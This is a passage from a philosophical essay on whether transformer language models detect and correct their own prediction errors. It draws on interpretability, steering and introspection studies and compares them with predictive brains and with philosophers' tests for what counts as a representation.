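Training adjusts a transformer's weights to reduce its prediction error, called the *loss*, much as learning corrects a bad model in a predictive brain. But a trained model normally runs without the loss, so it can't use it to detect errors.

A running model can still receive feedback as further input, for instance when a user objects to an answer or a program it wrote fails a test. If the model then revises its answer, this is closer to how a predictive brain revises its current hypothesis.

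A model that is told about an error may not correct it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used probes on a model's hidden states to find wrong steps in its solutions to school maths problems. The probes flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps. When told that a flagged step looked suspicious, the model corrected at most 21 of the errors (11.8%) and left the correct steps unchanged. The hidden states contained information about the errors, but the detector was outside the model.

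The model's output also becomes part of its input, which can make the model appear to monitor its internal states. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by altering its hidden states, and it sometimes broke off and started again. They then gave the off-topic text to the same model without altering its states. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when its states were altered. So the model could detect the problem from the text alone.

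### Signals from inside the network

Some signals do arise inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that make it decline to answer. These features are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name and declined. When the researchers activated its "known answer" features, it named a sport seemingly at random.

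This signal changes what the model does but responds to familiarity, not to mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because it recognised his name, and suppressing them eventually made it decline to answer.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that an answer already given is wrong. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer again. The model always gave its most probable answer, so an improvement couldn't come from random sampling.

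The model's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It approved 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones, so it detected only about a third of its errors. It changed its answer 97% of the time when it had detected an error and 27% of the time when it hadn't. About a third of the replacements for wrong answers were right, and accuracy rose to 79.2%.

The probability the model assigned to its answer did not predict which errors it would detect. Given one detected and one undetected error, a probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer identified the detected one about 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the best prediction from the model's outputs. This state couldn't depend on the later request to check the answer, because a transformer's attention doesn't extend to later text.

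To test whether the model uses this state, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages. The model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no ability. Restoring only the state at the line break, at one layer, brought it back to 0.89. But that state may carry the answer as well as an assessment of it, so the recovery doesn't prove that the model was using a ready-made error signal. Overwriting the state while leaving the answer intact made almost no difference, probably because the answer's last token carries much of the same information.

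In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that confidence affects behaviour. They gave the same model multiple-choice questions and let it decline to answer. They subtracted its average hidden state on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added this difference to its hidden states, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time under the strongest edit towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest edit towards high confidence. However, they had counted confidence as high when the best answer was far more probable than declining. The edit may therefore have directly changed the model's tendency to decline, as well as its confidence.

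*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the experiment most like a test for prediction error. Researchers put an unrelated word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. It usually called the word an accident. But it was more likely to accept the word as its own if they had injected the word's concept into its activity before the reply. Injecting the concept after the reply didn't have this effect.

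The model's answer therefore seems to depend on comparing the word with an earlier state, roughly as a predictive brain compares a signal with its prediction. A transformer's design doesn't require this comparison, but a network can learn to make it because attention gives it access to earlier states.

A model may also fail to correct an error that it is able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that two models corrected many more of their own errors when researchers added the word "Wait". Kumaran and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, may have learned to act on internal error signals when they revise an earlier step.

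### Does it matter that correction isn't built in?

A predictive brain constantly corrects its estimates without being prompted. A transformer does something similar only if training has produced a mechanism for it, and in several of these experiments researchers saw evidence of the mechanism only when they prompted the model for a check.

The two kinds of error also differ in what they are measured against. A brain's prediction error depends on its senses, and therefore on what happens when the animal acts. Gemma checks a trivia answer against the same stored information that produced it. If everything in its weights favoured "Warsaw", an internal check would approve "Warsaw" even if Poland had since moved its capital. Kiefer and Hohwy's internal measure of error has the same limitation. A failed test or a search result is closer to the feedback Gładziejewski describes, because it comes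 from outside the model and can result from something the model did.

However, constant correction also keeps a generative model in contact with the world, which is why Gładziejewski calls its detachment only partial. A text-only model is much more detached but has far fewer chances to register its own errors.

The lack of built-in correction matters little for Ramsey's own test. A representation has to be capable of being wrong, but this doesn't imply that the system using it has to be able to detect the error. If Kelvin's tide predictor controlled a harbour gate and one of its pulleys slipped, the gate would open at the wrong times and nothing in the machine would register the error. The machine would still be a model of the tide, though an inaccurate one.

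The difference matters more for Gładziejewski's version of the test, which requires error detection. He doesn't require it at every step, so an occasional check could be enough. But the check has to concern the same structure that resembles the target and guides action. Finding the two abilities somewhere in a system isn't enough, because simple robots can act without contact with their target and register errors using only receptors. Gemma's signal concerns its answers, and nobody has shown that those answers come from a map-like structure. The taxi network has something like a map, but the researchers had to supply the correction when it lost track of the taxi.

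Facchin notes that Lee has suggested dropping the error-detection condition, and Miłkowski the detachment condition. Without error detection, the taxi network would have a better chance of passing, but so would the capacitor in the imaginary smoke alarm, even without its timer. Dropping detachment might even allow a key to count as a representation, since its user soon notices if it doesn't match the lock.
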